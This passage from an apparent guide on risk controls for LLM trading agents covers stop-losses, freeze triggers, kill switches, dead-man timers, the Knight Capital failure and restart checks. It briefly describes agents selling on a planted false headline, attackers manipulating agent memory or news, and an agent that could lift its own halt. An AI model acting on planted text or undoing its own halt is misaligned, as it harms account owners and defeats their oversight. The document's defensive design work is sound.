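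If prices tend to rebound after falls, the stop does more damage because it sells before the rebound. If falls tend to continue, it can help. Kaminski and Lo model this with a single number, ρ, for how strongly one period's return carries over into the next. With reasonable settings, the stop raises returns if

ρ ≥ (expected return − safe return) ÷ volatility

The right-hand side is the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of return per unit of risk, and it has to cover the same length of time as ρ. A yearly Sharpe ratio of 1.00 is about 0.29 a month, so monthly returns meet the condition if their correlation with the previous month's returns is at least 0.29. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a somewhat weaker correlation might also be enough.

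A stop can also help when the market switches between good and bad periods. In their estimates for S&P stock index futures, returns average +22.3% a year in the good state and −39.0% in the bad one. If cash earns 3%, the stop raises returns when at least

(22.3 − 3) ÷ (22.3 + 39.0) = 31%

of the time out of the market falls in the bad state. The bad state seems to make up about 28% of all time, so the rule has to be only slightly better than chance at picking it.

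Kaminski and Lo tested their rule, which switches from US stocks to ten-year Treasury notes, on daily futures prices from January 1993 to November 2011. Short-term stops lowered returns over wide ranges of settings. Stops at intervals longer than a month did better, and in one version with monthly intervals, the return rose by 1.5% and volatility fell by 5%. The short-term result fits the theory, since Kaminski and Lo report a daily correlation of −0.06 for the stock index in their table, although they call it positive in the text.

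An owner should expect worse results than these. Kaminski and Lo assumed no trading costs, and their rule moves the money into bonds, which tended to do well after stocks had fallen. An account that moves to cash would miss that gain. They also studied an index rather than a single stock. The $97 stop in the example could trigger within hours, which makes it much more like the short-term stops that lost money than the monthly ones.

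Other studies also find that stop-losses reduce risk more consistently than they raise returns. Dai (2021), a thesis on US stocks, finds that stop-loss rules had lower average returns than an optimised benchmark but reduced overall and downside risk, especially in declining markets. Alpha Architect (2016) reviewed a paper that tested a 10% stop on a momentum strategy using data from 1926 to 2013, and concluded that stops can reduce drawdowns but that the extra trading costs money. AdvisorAnalyst (2025) cites work by Arratia and Dorador that allows for overnight gaps and still finds that stops can help reduce negative returns.

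The better reason to put a stop on an LLM agent is that the agent may be wrong in ways its owner has not thought of. *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!* (2010) argues, for older trading models, that a stop-loss can be worthwhile when a model may have left out something important, even if the model gives no reason for one. It describes a strategy with a simulated loss of about 25% over three days in 2007, at a leverage of eight. A bell curve fitted to the year before put the chance of such a loss at about one in a trillion. For the owner of the 300 shares, $150 a year would be a modest price for the protection a stop-loss gives.

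### When ordinary noise triggers the stop

A common objection to fixed stops is that they sell on price movements that mean nothing. This is correct for volatile stocks. If the price follows a random walk with no trend, the chance that it touches a stop at a distance d within T days is about

2 × Φ(−d ÷ (σ√T))

where σ is daily volatility and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. The table applies this to a $100 stock over five trading days. It compares a fixed stop 3% below the purchase price with one placed at three times daily volatility, and adjusts the number of shares to keep the planned loss at $900.

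| Daily volatility | Chance that the fixed 3% stop triggers | Scaled stop | Chance that the scaled stop triggers | Shares for a $900 loss at the scaled stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | $97 | 18% | 300 |
| 2% | 50% | $94 | 18% | 150 |
| 3% | 65% | $91 | 18% | 100 |

The fixed stop at $97 is reasonable for a calm stock but nearly useless for a volatile one, where it triggers in two weeks out of three. Scaling the distance with the stock's volatility keeps the chance of a false sale the same for every stock. The number of shares has to shrink as the distance grows, because 300 shares with a stop at $91 would lose $2,700.

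Losses from false sales add up if the agent buys the shares back. It can do so at its next decision, and if the price has returned to $100 by then, the owner has lost $900 and could lose another $900. The daily loss limit of $1,500 would allow this second purchase but block a third. Wang and Saxena list cool-off intervals alongside stop-losses as ways to contain losses. Here, a cool-off interval could block purchases of the same stock for the rest of the day.

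It is unclear whether scaled stops also earn more. Kaminski and Lo set their thresholds in standard deviations but did not compare them with fixed percentages. Research Affiliates cites a 2009 study by Lei and Li in which trailing stops reduced risk better than fixed stops, but this is a different comparison.

The code should calculate the stop distance once, when the agent buys. If the code recalculates it during a crash, higher volatility widens the distance and moves the stop down just as the price approaches it. The stop recorded in *mandate* avoids this because it doesn't change after entry.

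Volatility scaling also fails when prices are calm but a large jump is possible. While the Swiss National Bank held the euro above 1.20 francs, the exchange rate barely moved. With a daily volatility of, say, 0.1%, the rule would have set the stop only 0.3% away, and a budget of $900 would have allowed a position of $300,000. The fall to 1.0400 would have cost $40,000. The owner should therefore calculate the position size twice, once from volatility and once from the largest plausible jump, and use the smaller result. For a $100 stock with a daily volatility of 2% and a possible jump of $12, the first calculation allows 150 shares and the second 75, so the agent may hold 75.

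## Setting the trigger for an automatic freeze

A stop-loss protects shares the agent already holds, but it doesn't keep the agent from buying more during a crash based on prices it read four minutes earlier. A fast path prevents this by freezing the agent's orders when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. The code is short, and most of the work is choosing the threshold.

### The fast path, step by step

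The code runs in the gateway or the supervisor, once a second while the market is open, and no step calls the LLM. For the example's agent it could look like this:

1. Read the bid and the ask from the broker's or exchange's feed, with their time stamp.
2. Take the midpoint of the two and compute its change over the last 60 seconds.
3. Compare the change with the threshold, for example a fall of 1%.
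4. If the fall is larger, reject every new order from the agent.
5. Cancel the agent's resting purchases, but leave the stop-loss in place.
6. Start a ten-minute timer, and resume only if the market has calmed down by the end.

Wang and Saxena simulated a similar rule, which freezes new orders for ten minutes after a fall of more than three standard deviations within 60 seconds. They also recommend cancelling non-essential resting orders and not starting a new round of reasoning during the shock.

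Resting buy orders are dangerous because they fill when the price falls. If the agent has left an order to buy 100 shares at $99 and the stock drops to $91, the order fills on the way down and the shares lose $800.

The freeze has to last longer than the agent takes to decide. An agent that read the market just before the trigger sends its order up to 240 seconds later, after a two-minute freeze has ended. A ten-minute freeze covers a normal round but not one that takes 900 seconds. A safer design has the code that fetches the prices stamp each order with the time of the reading, so that the gateway can reject any order based on prices read before the freeze ended. The agent then needs a full new round, so with a ten-minute freeze its first order goes out about 14 minutes after the trigger.

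### What to measure

A price fall is the obvious trigger, but it misses several failures. The settings in the table are illustrations for the example's agent.

| Trigger | Setting | Failure it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price move | A fall of 1% in 60 seconds | A crash, or a headline that others are selling on | A slow slide |
| Spread | 40 cents instead of the usual 4, for five seconds | Buyers withdrawing before anyone trades | A fall in which buyers stay in the market |
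| Volatility jump | Four times the normal level over five minutes | Violent swings that cancel out | A single sudden drop |
| Account loss | $1,500 in a day | A slow slide, or a series of bad trades in a calm market | A crash, until the money is gone |
| Order rate | More than 15 orders an hour | Code that keeps resending an order | One bad order |
| Stale data | No new quote for 30 seconds | A dead feed | Wrong prices with fresh time stamps |

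The first three triggers are on Wang and Saxena's list of shock signals, and the others also catch faults in the agent itself. Any one of them should be enough to freeze the agent, but six triggers that each misfire once a month cause a false halt more than once a week.

A stock that falls a steady 0.25% a minute loses 14% in an hour without ever reaching a 1% threshold for one-minute moves. A second price trigger with a longer window, such as 3% in 30 minutes, would catch the fall.

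A trigger based on headlines would miss most sudden price moves. Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, matched price jumps in 300 New York stocks with five years of Bloomberg articles. After they removed market-wide moves and overlapping events, only 1,073 of 106,680 clusters of jumps were related to news. Companies publish most of their major news outside trading hours, which partly explains the low figure. Volatility tended to build up before jumps unrelated to news, so a volatility trigger may give some warning of those, but jumps that followed news came abruptly.

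### How often a threshold trips by accident

Suppose the stock has a daily volatility of 2%. A trading day has 390 minutes, so the standard deviation of a one-minute return is

2% ÷ √390 ≈ 0.10%

If returns followed a bell curve, a one-minute fall of more than three standard deviations, or 0.30%, would have a probability of 0.00135. In a 390-minute trading day, it would happen 0.00135 × 390 ≈ 0.5 times, or about once every two days. A fall of more than five standard deviations would happen about once in 35 years.

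These figures assume one check a minute. Code that checks the previous 60 seconds every second has many more chances to find a large fall, because the worst 60 seconds rarely begin exactly on the minute. By a standard approximation, the three-deviation trigger would then trip roughly four times a day and the five-deviation trigger about once in two years.

Real prices trip both much more often, because extreme moves are far more common than a bell curve predicts (returns have "fat tails"). Joulin, Lefevre and colleagues (2008), in *Stock price jumps*, counted one-minute moves in more than 160 US stocks over 149 trading days in 2005 and 2006. They compared the size of each move, up or down, with the average size over 120 minutes. Each stock moved by more than four times the average seven to eight times a day, and by more than eight times the average about once every day and a half. On a bell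 curve, eight times the average size is about 6.4 standard deviations, and a stock would exceed it less than once every 50,000 years.

The next table uses these counts to give rough estimates for the example, assuming that half of the moves are falls and that the counts shrink with the fourth power of the threshold, as Joulin and colleagues found. The last column shows how long the trigger takes to react when the price falls steadily by 9% over five minutes.

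| Threshold | Fall in one minute | On a bell curve | Estimate with fat tails | Reaction in the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.30% | Once in two days | About 5 a day | 10 seconds |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.51% | Once in 35 years | A little under 1 a day | 17 seconds |
| 10 standard deviations | 1.01% | Never | About once a month | 34 seconds |

The loosest threshold, a 1% fall, looks best for this agent. With a tighter one, five false halts of ten minutes each would freeze the agent for 13% of the trading day. Waiting for the 1% fall delays the halt by 24 seconds in the crash, while the agent needs 240 seconds to react. Wang and Saxena's fast path also kept most of its effect and caused fewer false halts when they raised its threshold from three standard deviations to five. A tighter threshold makes more sense for an agent that trades every few seconds.

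The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Marcaccioli and colleagues used a threshold of about 4.36 standard deviations, which should produce one false jump per stock in 100 days if returns follow a bell curve. They found an average of 0.70 jumps per stock per day. That is 70 times the bell-curve rate, but only about a third of what the fourth-power rule would predict from the older counts. They excluded days with little trading, corrected for the time of day, and left out the first and last 15 minutes. The rate also varied widely between stocks, from 0.25 to 3.26 jumps a day.

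### Calibrating on past data

Because the counts depend so much on the stock and the method, the owner should run the complete rule, including the timer, over at least a year of past prices for the same stock. Prices recorded every second are best, since one-minute prices hide some of the falls that the live code will detect. The owner then counts the freezes at several thresholds, picks the lowest threshold that causes an acceptable number, perhaps one freeze a month, and tests it on a different year. Even if there are no false freezes in 250 days, the true rate could still be about one in 83 days.

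The right threshold depends on the time of day because prices move most near the open and the close. If volatility in the first half hour is twice its daily average, a threshold of three ordinary standard deviations is only 1.5 standard deviations for that period, and about two of those 30 minutes will cross it even if returns are normally distributed. The owner can set a higher threshold for the first half hour or keep the agent from trading then.

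The volatility estimate should not react too much to a single jump. Suppose one minute in a day brings a 2% move and all the others are ordinary. The usual formula then raises the one-minute standard deviation from 0.10% to 0.14%. Marcaccioli and colleagues instead multiply the size of each return by that of its neighbour and average the products:

σ² = (π ÷ 2K) × (|r₁||r₂| + |r₂||r₃| + …), with K = 390 products

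A large return next to an ordinary one adds little to this sum, so the estimate rises only to about 0.106%.

Exchanges face a similar task when they set their own trading pauses. According to The TRADE's *ESMA firms up rules of engagement amid market turbulence* (2025), ESMA wants their methods to consider an instrument's liquidity, price level and volatility, and changes to be based on statistical evidence where possible. Price level matters because a one-cent move in a $2 stock is 0.5%, so a 0.30% threshold would trip on the smallest possible change.

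Traders could also set off the trigger on purpose by pushing the price of a thinly traded stock. Moving the price of a large company's shares would be expensive, and they would gain little if the trigger only froze one small account.

### A stricter condition for resuming

Suppose the code freezes the agent after a 1% fall in one minute and releases it as soon as the latest one-minute fall is less than 1%. If the price falls 1.1% in one minute and 0.9% in the next, the agent can trade again while the stock is still dropping fast. If the one-minute fall hovers around 1%, the freeze would switch on and off every few seconds.

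Hysteresis, a stricter condition for resuming than for halting, avoids this. A thermostat works the same way when it turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. The freeze could begin with a 1% fall and end only after ten minutes without a one-minute move of more than 0.3% in either direction. Any larger move restarts the timer.

This makes the length of the freeze depend on the market. If price moves follow a bell curve and the system checks once a minute, the freeze lasts little more than ten minutes when volatility returns to normal immediately. At twice the normal volatility, it lasts about 24 minutes on average, and at three times, more than two hours. That may be too strict for an agent meant to trade on volatile days, so its owner could allow moves of 0.5%.

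Markets take time to settle after a price jump. Joulin and colleagues found that after a jump without news, the excess volatility falls in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so about a third of what remains after one minute is still there after ten. After a jump caused by news, it falls in inverse proportion to time, so only about a tenth is left after ten minutes. A fixed ten-minute pause would therefore often end too early after a jump without news.

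### Whether sales should pass during a freeze

A freeze that lets all sales through can't stop the agent from selling by mistake. That is a reason to block every order, even though selling is how an owner gets out of a crash. Wang and Saxena gave three LLMs an unsourced headline about an SEC investigation, and the models sold in 77% to 100% of cases, nearly always the whole position.

The better rule depends on who sends the order. The gateway blocks the model's purchases and sales but lets through the stop-loss at $97, the supervisor's exits and orders the owner places by hand. The shares then still have protection that doesn't depend on the LLM's judgment. If the owner has no stop-loss or supervisor, the freeze would block the only exit that works unattended, so the gateway should let the agent's sales through despite the risk of a false headline.

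The code has to check that every exempt order reduces risk. For the shares in the example, the ban on selling more than the account holds is enough. With options, selling can increase risk, as it does when the order sells the protective put of a spread. The code should compute the worst-case loss before and after the order, and let the order pass only if that loss shrinks.

### A breaker that sells

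Some circuit breakers sell when the trigger trips. The preprint *FinRL-DeepSeek Risk-First Architecture Structural Constraints for LLM-Driven Trading Agents* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, adds such a breaker to an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which trades bring the highest reward. *FinRL-DeepSeek* (Benhenda, 2025) had already given a reinforcement learning agent an LLM's risk assessments and trading recommendations, drawn from financial news. The 2026 preprint reports that a standard learning agent ignores these signals and follows price momentum, so its design, Risk-First, forces the agent to act on the LLM's alerts.

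Risk-First has three parts. A variance filter discards hallucinated alerts, presumably by checking how much the LLM's outputs vary. A penalty during training discourages dangerous exposure, and a deterministic circuit breaker forces the agent to liquidate its assets. In a test on the NASDAQ with DeepSeek-V3 and an archive of financial news, the three parts together reduced the maximum drawdown from 58.37% to 56.09% and raised returns.

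This is a small improvement. An account that peaked at $30,000 would have lost $16,827 instead of $17,511. The abstract doesn't give the test period or the level at which the breaker sells, and it reports only one combined result for all three parts, so the breaker may have contributed nothing. A breaker that sold everything after a 20% drawdown and stayed out would have kept the drawdown near 20%, unless prices had jumped past that level. This one must have sold late, let the agent buy back in, or reacted to something other than the drawdown.

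If the breaker reacts to the LLM's alerts, as the design's aim suggests, it is deterministic but still depends on the model, so a false headline could set it off. Forced selling also makes every error more expensive than a freeze would. A false freeze makes the example's agent miss two or three decisions, but after a false sale it pays the spread on 300 shares and loses any rebound that happens before it buys them back.

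### When the feed is wrong

Trading firms already check incoming prices. FIA (2015), the futures industry's trade association, described a "market data reasonability check" in a letter to China's securities regulator. The check compares each new price with earlier ones and raises an alert or blocks an order if the difference is too large. In effect this is a price trigger, because a crash also produces a large difference.

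A fast path can freeze the agent without first determining whether a price fall is real or a data error. If a faulty feed sends $9.95 instead of $99.50, the agent freezes over a fall that never happened, but an agent with bad data shouldn't be trading anyway. Discarding the unusual price would be worse, as FXCM's seatbelts showed.

The false price can do more harm after the freeze. If the code updates its volatility estimate from the same feed, the false fall and the rebound raise the one-minute standard deviation from 0.10% to more than 16%. A real crash then won't reach a threshold of three standard deviations for the rest of the day. Multiplying neighbouring returns doesn't help, because the two false returns are neighbours. The code should therefore compute the threshold each evening from cleaned prices and keep it fixed the next day.

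A feed can also hide a shock. If it keeps repeating $100 while the stock falls to $91, the computed change is zero and the price trigger never trips. The stale-data trigger catches this if it checks the exchange's time stamp rather than whether the price has changed, because a quiet stock can trade at the same price for minutes. If the feed puts fresh time stamps on old prices, only a comparison with a second feed from a different supplier will reveal the fault. A gap of more than 1% between the two feeds for five seconds is a good reason to freeze, whichever feed is right.

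The trigger should use prices from the broker or exchange, never from text that the LLM has read or summarised. Otherwise, anyone who can plant a sentence in the agent's news could set off a freeze or prevent one. Wang and Saxena want loss limits to run on broker or exchange data for the same reason.

### Replaying crashes and adding delays

Calm weeks show how often the trigger misfires but not whether it works in a crash. The owner can test that by connecting the agent to a paper account and replacing the live feed with recorded or invented crash prices, played at real-time speed.

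| What the owner feeds in or delays | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Prices from a past crash | A freeze within a second of crossing the threshold, and no later order from the agent |
| The same prices, with model replies that take 1 second, 900 seconds or forever | A freeze at the same second in all three runs |
| A steady fall of 0.25% a minute | A freeze by the trigger with the longer window |
| A single price of $9.95 | A freeze, and an unchanged threshold afterwards |
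| A repeated price with an old time stamp | A freeze after 30 seconds |
| A price that swings around the threshold | One long freeze |
| A broker that confirms a cancellation 20 seconds late | The code treats the order as live until the confirmation arrives |

The test with delayed model replies is the most important. If the freeze comes later when the model is slower, some step of the fast path is waiting for an LLM call, even if the design rules that out. The price check may simply be running in the same loop as the agent, where it can't start until the agent has finished its round.

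The owner should also try to send an order through the agent's normal tools during the freeze, because a "frozen" log entry doesn't prove that orders are blocked.

Published tests offer few examples to follow when setting the trigger. Xia and colleagues found that only 47 of 80 agents tested in a full trading loop came with a report of how their simulated orders were executed. There are also few past crashes to test against, and a threshold tuned to catch three of them may miss the fourth. Adding invented crashes of different speeds and depths helps. Recorded prices can't react to the agent's trades, but this hardly matters for an account of 300 shares.

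Real freezes also provide test cases. Wang and Saxena recommend replaying the day with clean data after a crisis to identify corrupted signals. If the trigger doesn't trip on the clean prices, bad data from the feed caused the freeze, and raising the threshold would be the wrong fix.

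## Stopping the agent and letting it start again

A freeze that ends after ten calm minutes is enough for a price shock. But if the problem is with the agent itself, such as a bug, a false entry in its memory or a stolen password, it will still be there when the freeze ends. The owner then needs a kill switch that stays on until a person resets it, and has to decide how much of the agent's activity it should stop.

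### Degrees of stopping

Suppose the example's agent holds its 300 shares at $100, with a stop-loss at $97 waiting at the broker. It also has a resting order to buy 100 more at $99, and the model is halfway through a 240-second round.

| Degree | What happens | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Block new orders | The gateway rejects whatever the model decides in two minutes | The agent has bought one half of a hedge and can't send the other |
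| Cancel resting orders | The purchase at $99 disappears | The stop-loss at $97 disappears too |
| Flatten | The supervisor sells the 300 shares | Few buyers are left, or the price is about to recover |
| Revoke the credentials | The agent can't reach the account at all | Resting orders stay live, and a supervisor with the same key loses access too |

A hedge is a second position that gains when the first one loses. Suppose an agent that may sell short buys 300 shares of one bank at $100 and places an order to short 600 shares of a similar bank at $50. If both banks fall 10%, the $3,000 gain on the short sale offsets the $3,000 loss on the shares it bought. If the kill switch cancels the short sale before it fills, only the loss remains. The software therefore needs a record of which orders belong together. Selling the unmatched shares is safer than completing the hedge, because it opens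 no new position during a halt. If the agent has already shorted 200 of the 600 shares, they offset 100 of the shares it owns, and the supervisor sells the other 200.

Flattening is cheap in a calm market. Selling 300 shares costs about $6 compared with the midpoint when the bid-ask spread is four cents, but $300 if the spread has widened to $2. That cost is worth paying when the agent has built up a position the owner never wanted, or when nobody can watch the account. A supervisor that closes a put spread has to buy back the put it sold before it sells the protective one, or the account is briefly exposed to the larger loss.

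Revoking an agent's key does not cancel the orders it has already placed. According to CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)*, when the largest US futures exchange operator closes a disruptive customer's connection, existing orders stay active unless the customer has a separate cancellation service switched on. An owner who plans to rely on the disconnect button in a broker's app should test whether it also cancels the agent's waiting orders.

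The usual sequence is to block new orders, cancel pending purchases, close open positions if necessary, and revoke the agent's API key last. Closing positions before blocking orders would let the agent buy the shares back. If somebody has stolen the key, the owner should revoke it first and do the rest by hand in the broker's app.

### The kill functionality in RTS 6

EU trading firms must have a kill switch. Article 12 of RTS 6, the European Commission's rules for algorithmic trading, requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, including its clients' orders, on any or all of the markets it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, since otherwise it could only cancel everything.

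Article 12 covers only cancelling orders. Article 14 covers the rest more loosely, requiring the firm to have a policy for using the kill functionality, arrangements for shutting down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and another way to manage the remaining orders and positions. The firm must test these arrangements every year.

In *Kill functionality* (2017), the regulator ESMA accepts a mix of switches and procedures, as long as a single decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset of them. A firm with separate systems for shares, futures and options therefore doesn't have to connect them all to one button, but a procedure that begins with a meeting would presumably be too slow.

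For the agent in the example, cancelling only some orders is more useful than cancelling all of them. CQG, a trading software company, built its *Emergency Controls* page for the EU rule. The page lets the user cancel orders by account, trader, contract or algorithm, and limit the cancellation to buy or sell orders. Cancelling only buy orders removes the order at $99 and leaves the stop-loss in place. An owner who also trades by hand in the same account can have the gateway label each of the agent's orders, so that they can be cancelled separately.

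The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's orders at the member's request when a technical problem prevents the member from doing so itself. Venues must also be able to cancel orders when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, and after the venue or the regulator has suspended trading.

Firms that rent an algorithm also risk depending on the provider to stop it, as do many owners of LLM agents. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA wants outsourcing contracts to let the firm suspend the algorithm without the provider's consent or help. An owner whose agent runs on somebody else's platform should likewise be able to cut it off at the broker, because the platform's stop button may fail along with the platform.

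It is unclear how many firms have a kill switch for AI. Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks lacked AI-model kill switches or failure-reporting protocols. That figure is hard to use because a bank with a working switch but no reporting protocol might count among the 72%, and because most of banks' AI models don't trade.

### Kill switches at exchanges

Exchanges offer kill switches to their members and to the clearing firms that guarantee the members' trades. Retail customers can't use these switches, but the switches are a good model for an owner building one.

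CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* says a clearing firm can stop a single connection, a trading firm or everything it guarantees, and that these three levels work independently. The switch blocks new orders and cancels waiting ones, including those that would otherwise stay in force for days. However, CME Group's *Kill Switch* says it doesn't cancel mass quotes, which are prices that market makers submit in bulk. It also doesn't cancel any order while the market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens, so an order that somebody tries to kill 20 seconds before the open can still execute. The technical version of *Kill Switch* promises only best efforts and tells customers to confirm with the exchange what happened to their orders.

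Exchanges differ more in how a block ends. According to Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*, a block on the company's futures exchange lasts until the member has the trade desk reset it or the system restarts for the next trading segment, whichever comes first. If the restart comes first and the faulty program is still running, it can trade again without anyone's approval. The agent's owner should therefore make the gateway's block last until someone releases it, and store it on disk so that it survives a restart.

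Cboe's *Cancel Orders (Kill Switch)* requires a clearing firm to contact the trade desk to lift a block it imposed, but lets a member lift its own block with an electronic message. An agent with permission to send that message could undo its own halt.

FX News Group's *Cboe Futures Exchange to provide “Kill Switch” functionality via Secure Web API* describes an arrangement that would suit an agent better. A member's software can impose a block, but lifting it on the same day requires a call to the trade desk. The owner can copy this by giving the supervisor a login that can halt the agent but not release it, so that only the owner can release it, from their phone.

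### When the connection drops

Cancel-on-disconnect automatically removes a trader's waiting orders when the connection to the exchange fails. CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* covers involuntary disconnections and leaves good-till-cancelled and good-till-date orders in place, so a stop-loss entered until further notice remains, while one entered for a single day is cancelled. The user has to re-enter any cancelled orders. TMX's *Cancel on Disconnect* describes a similar rule at Toronto's exchange operator, which also keeps orders meant for the closing auction. TMX blocks the connection too, but automatically unblocks it after a short time so that the trader can reconnect.

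On the crypto exchange Deribit, the trader chooses which orders are cancelled when the connection drops. Deribit's *Cancel On Disconnect* explains that the function is never on by default and covers only orders that the trader has marked or sent over a connection set up for it. An owner who assumes that it is automatic therefore has no such protection. An owner can mark the agent's purchases and leave the stop-loss unmarked, which is the right combination.

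A connection can also stay open after the program behind it has hung. To handle this, Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* uses heartbeats, short messages that a member's system sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. If no message arrives for two intervals, which is ten seconds at the recommended five-second interval, the exchange cancels the open orders.

None of these functions directly protects the owner of the 300 shares, because the connection to the exchange is the broker's and stays up when a customer's agent crashes. The gateway has to protect the owner instead. If it runs on a different machine from the agent, it can cancel the agent's purchases when the agent stops responding.

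### A timer that somebody has to renew

Some crypto exchanges offer a dead-man's timer, named after the pedal that stops a train when the driver releases it. The trader's software sends a request such as "cancel all my orders in 60 seconds" and repeats it before the time is up. Each repeat resets the timer to 60 seconds. If the software crashes or loses its connection, the repeats stop and the exchange cancels the orders within a minute.

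The example's agent can't use a 60-second timer by itself. If it renews the timer once per round, the exchange cancels its orders 60 seconds later, so they are in the market for only a quarter of a 240-second round. A timer longer than the slowest round would work, but if some rounds take 900 seconds, the orders could stay live for more than 15 minutes after a crash.

A helper process solves this. This small program, which contains no LLM, renews the timer every 15 seconds, so the orders stay open even if two renewals in a row get lost. But the renewals now show only that the helper is running. If the model provider has an outage at 10:00, the helper can keep the agent's orders open until the market closes.

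Before each renewal, the helper should therefore check that the price feed is current, that no freeze is in force and that the agent has recently completed a round. The time limit for "recently" depends on how long the slow rounds take. If one round in 20 takes 900 seconds and the rest take 240, a ten-minute limit would cancel healthy orders about once every 90 minutes. A 16-minute limit avoids this, and the orders then disappear at most 17 minutes after the last completed round. This is slow, but the price trigger covers market shocks in the meantime.

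Even a completed round doesn't prove that the model is working properly. A model that receives an empty news file and answers "hold" every time still completes all its rounds. The owner can have the model repeat the latest price in each answer and have the helper compare it with the broker's price. A match proves only that current data reached the model, not that its decision was good.

Like a kill switch that cancels everything, the timer may cancel the stop-loss too. It also leaves the positions open and doesn't block new orders. If the exchange can't exempt the stop-loss, a supervisor on another machine has to take over closing the positions.

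### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

In 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital sent unwanted orders for 45 minutes while staff looked for the cause. Knight was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. No LLM was involved. The account below follows the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

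Knight's order router split each customer order (the parent) into smaller orders (children) and sent those to the market. The router still contained a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had a counter that stopped it once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

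In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for the New York Stock Exchange's new retail order program. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight installed the code in stages on its eight servers, but a technician missed one. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

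The first warnings came at about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When customers' orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server, they activated Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders after the parent orders were filled. From 212 customer orders, Knight got more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks. By the time it stopped, Knight owned about $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and was short about $3.15 billion of 74 others. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran.

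Knight's staff made things worse with their first repair. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, so the old code began to run on those servers too. Someone whose trading agent misbehaves may be tempted to make a similar mistake by restoring yesterday's prompt while the agent is still trading. The repair should wait until the orders have stopped. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

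Several of the stops in this section would have failed at Knight. Cancel-on-disconnect and a dead-man's timer act when a system stops communicating, but Knight's router was still sending orders. A cap on order prices existed, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the open. Cancelling the waiting orders would have helped only briefly, since the router kept sending new ones.

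Two automatic checks would have worked. One would have compared the orders leaving the router with those that entered it, and stopped the router at the first surplus order. Part of Knight's system had already registered that the parent orders were filled, but it didn't pass this on to the router.

The other is a position limit that blocks orders. The unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew evenly over the 45 minutes, they passed $2 million in about one second. Even a loose limit of $500 million for the whole firm would have stopped the router after three and a half minutes, at a loss of perhaps $35 million. Knight relied on people to watch a screen that showed the positions without the limits, gave no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight already had the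 necessary technology, because one of its trading groups used automatic shutdowns for some strategies.

Knight paid $12 million to settle, in the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the market access rule.

Faulty code that keeps resending one order can generate millions of orders, even if the agent needs 240 seconds per decision. The owner's cap of 15 orders an hour would stop that within seconds, provided the gateway enforces the cap and not the faulty code.

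### Letting the agent start again

Before restarting the agent, the owner should copy the positions, open orders and cash from the broker and correct the stop-loss to match, because the agent's own records may be wrong. Suppose the agent's log shows 300 shares and no open orders, but the broker shows 400 shares because the purchase at $99 filled just before the cancellation arrived. If the agent restarts from its log, the stop-loss will cover only 300 of the 400 shares. RTS 6 requires firms to reconcile their logs with the records of their brokers and markets, in real time if those provide the data in real time.

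The next step is to find the cause, because the fault may remain even when the market is calm. The owner should be able to tell from the log whether the halt came from a real price move, a bad feed, a bug, a model error or an outage. If not, the agent should stay off or be allowed only to sell what it holds. Any repair needs a record of what changed, when, who changed it and who approved it. RTS 6 also requires firms to keep this record.

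An agent with a memory can carry the fault through a restart. If it sold on a false headline about fraud, its notes may still contain "company under investigation", in which case it will sell again in the first round. Wang and Saxena list memory as one of the places where an attacker can manipulate a trading agent. The simplest remedy is to restore a copy of the memory from before the incident. This also deletes useful notes, so the owner may prefer to remove the false entries one by one, at the risk of missing one. The owner should also empty any queue of unsent orders and block the source of the false headline until someone has checked it.

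The model may have changed too, if the provider updated it during the halt. ESMA calls it good practice for firms to consider retesting after they retrain a machine learning component, replace an outside provider or change the logic of their kill switch. A reasonable retest for the example's agent is to run the repaired version several times in a paper account, replaying the hours before the incident.

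After that, the agent can resume at a smaller size. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), which covers ten firms that trade with their own money, reports that firms introduced algorithms slowly and in phases, and describes small, closely watched pilot trades as good practice. The review is about new algorithms, but an agent that has just failed calls for at least as much caution. The owner could cap its orders at 30 shares for the first day, 100 for the rest of the week and the usual 500 after that. A repeat of the fault on the first day would then cost a small fraction of what it could at full size.

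One good day is weak evidence because a trading day has only about 97 rounds. Even if none goes wrong, the true rate of faulty rounds could be around 3%. The replay matters more than the number of quiet days because a fault that appears only in a crash won't show up in a calm week.

The agent must have no part in approving its own restart, and neither should another LLM that reads the same news. Under RTS 6, a person designated by senior management authorises substantial updates. In a firm, that person should not be the trader whose profits depend on the agent. A private owner has no such colleague and may be eager to win back the loss. A fixed rule can help, such as never restarting the agent on the day of a kill, whatever the reason. The owner will miss some good trades, but for an account of this size, a day without trading costs little money.

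### A drill and what to record

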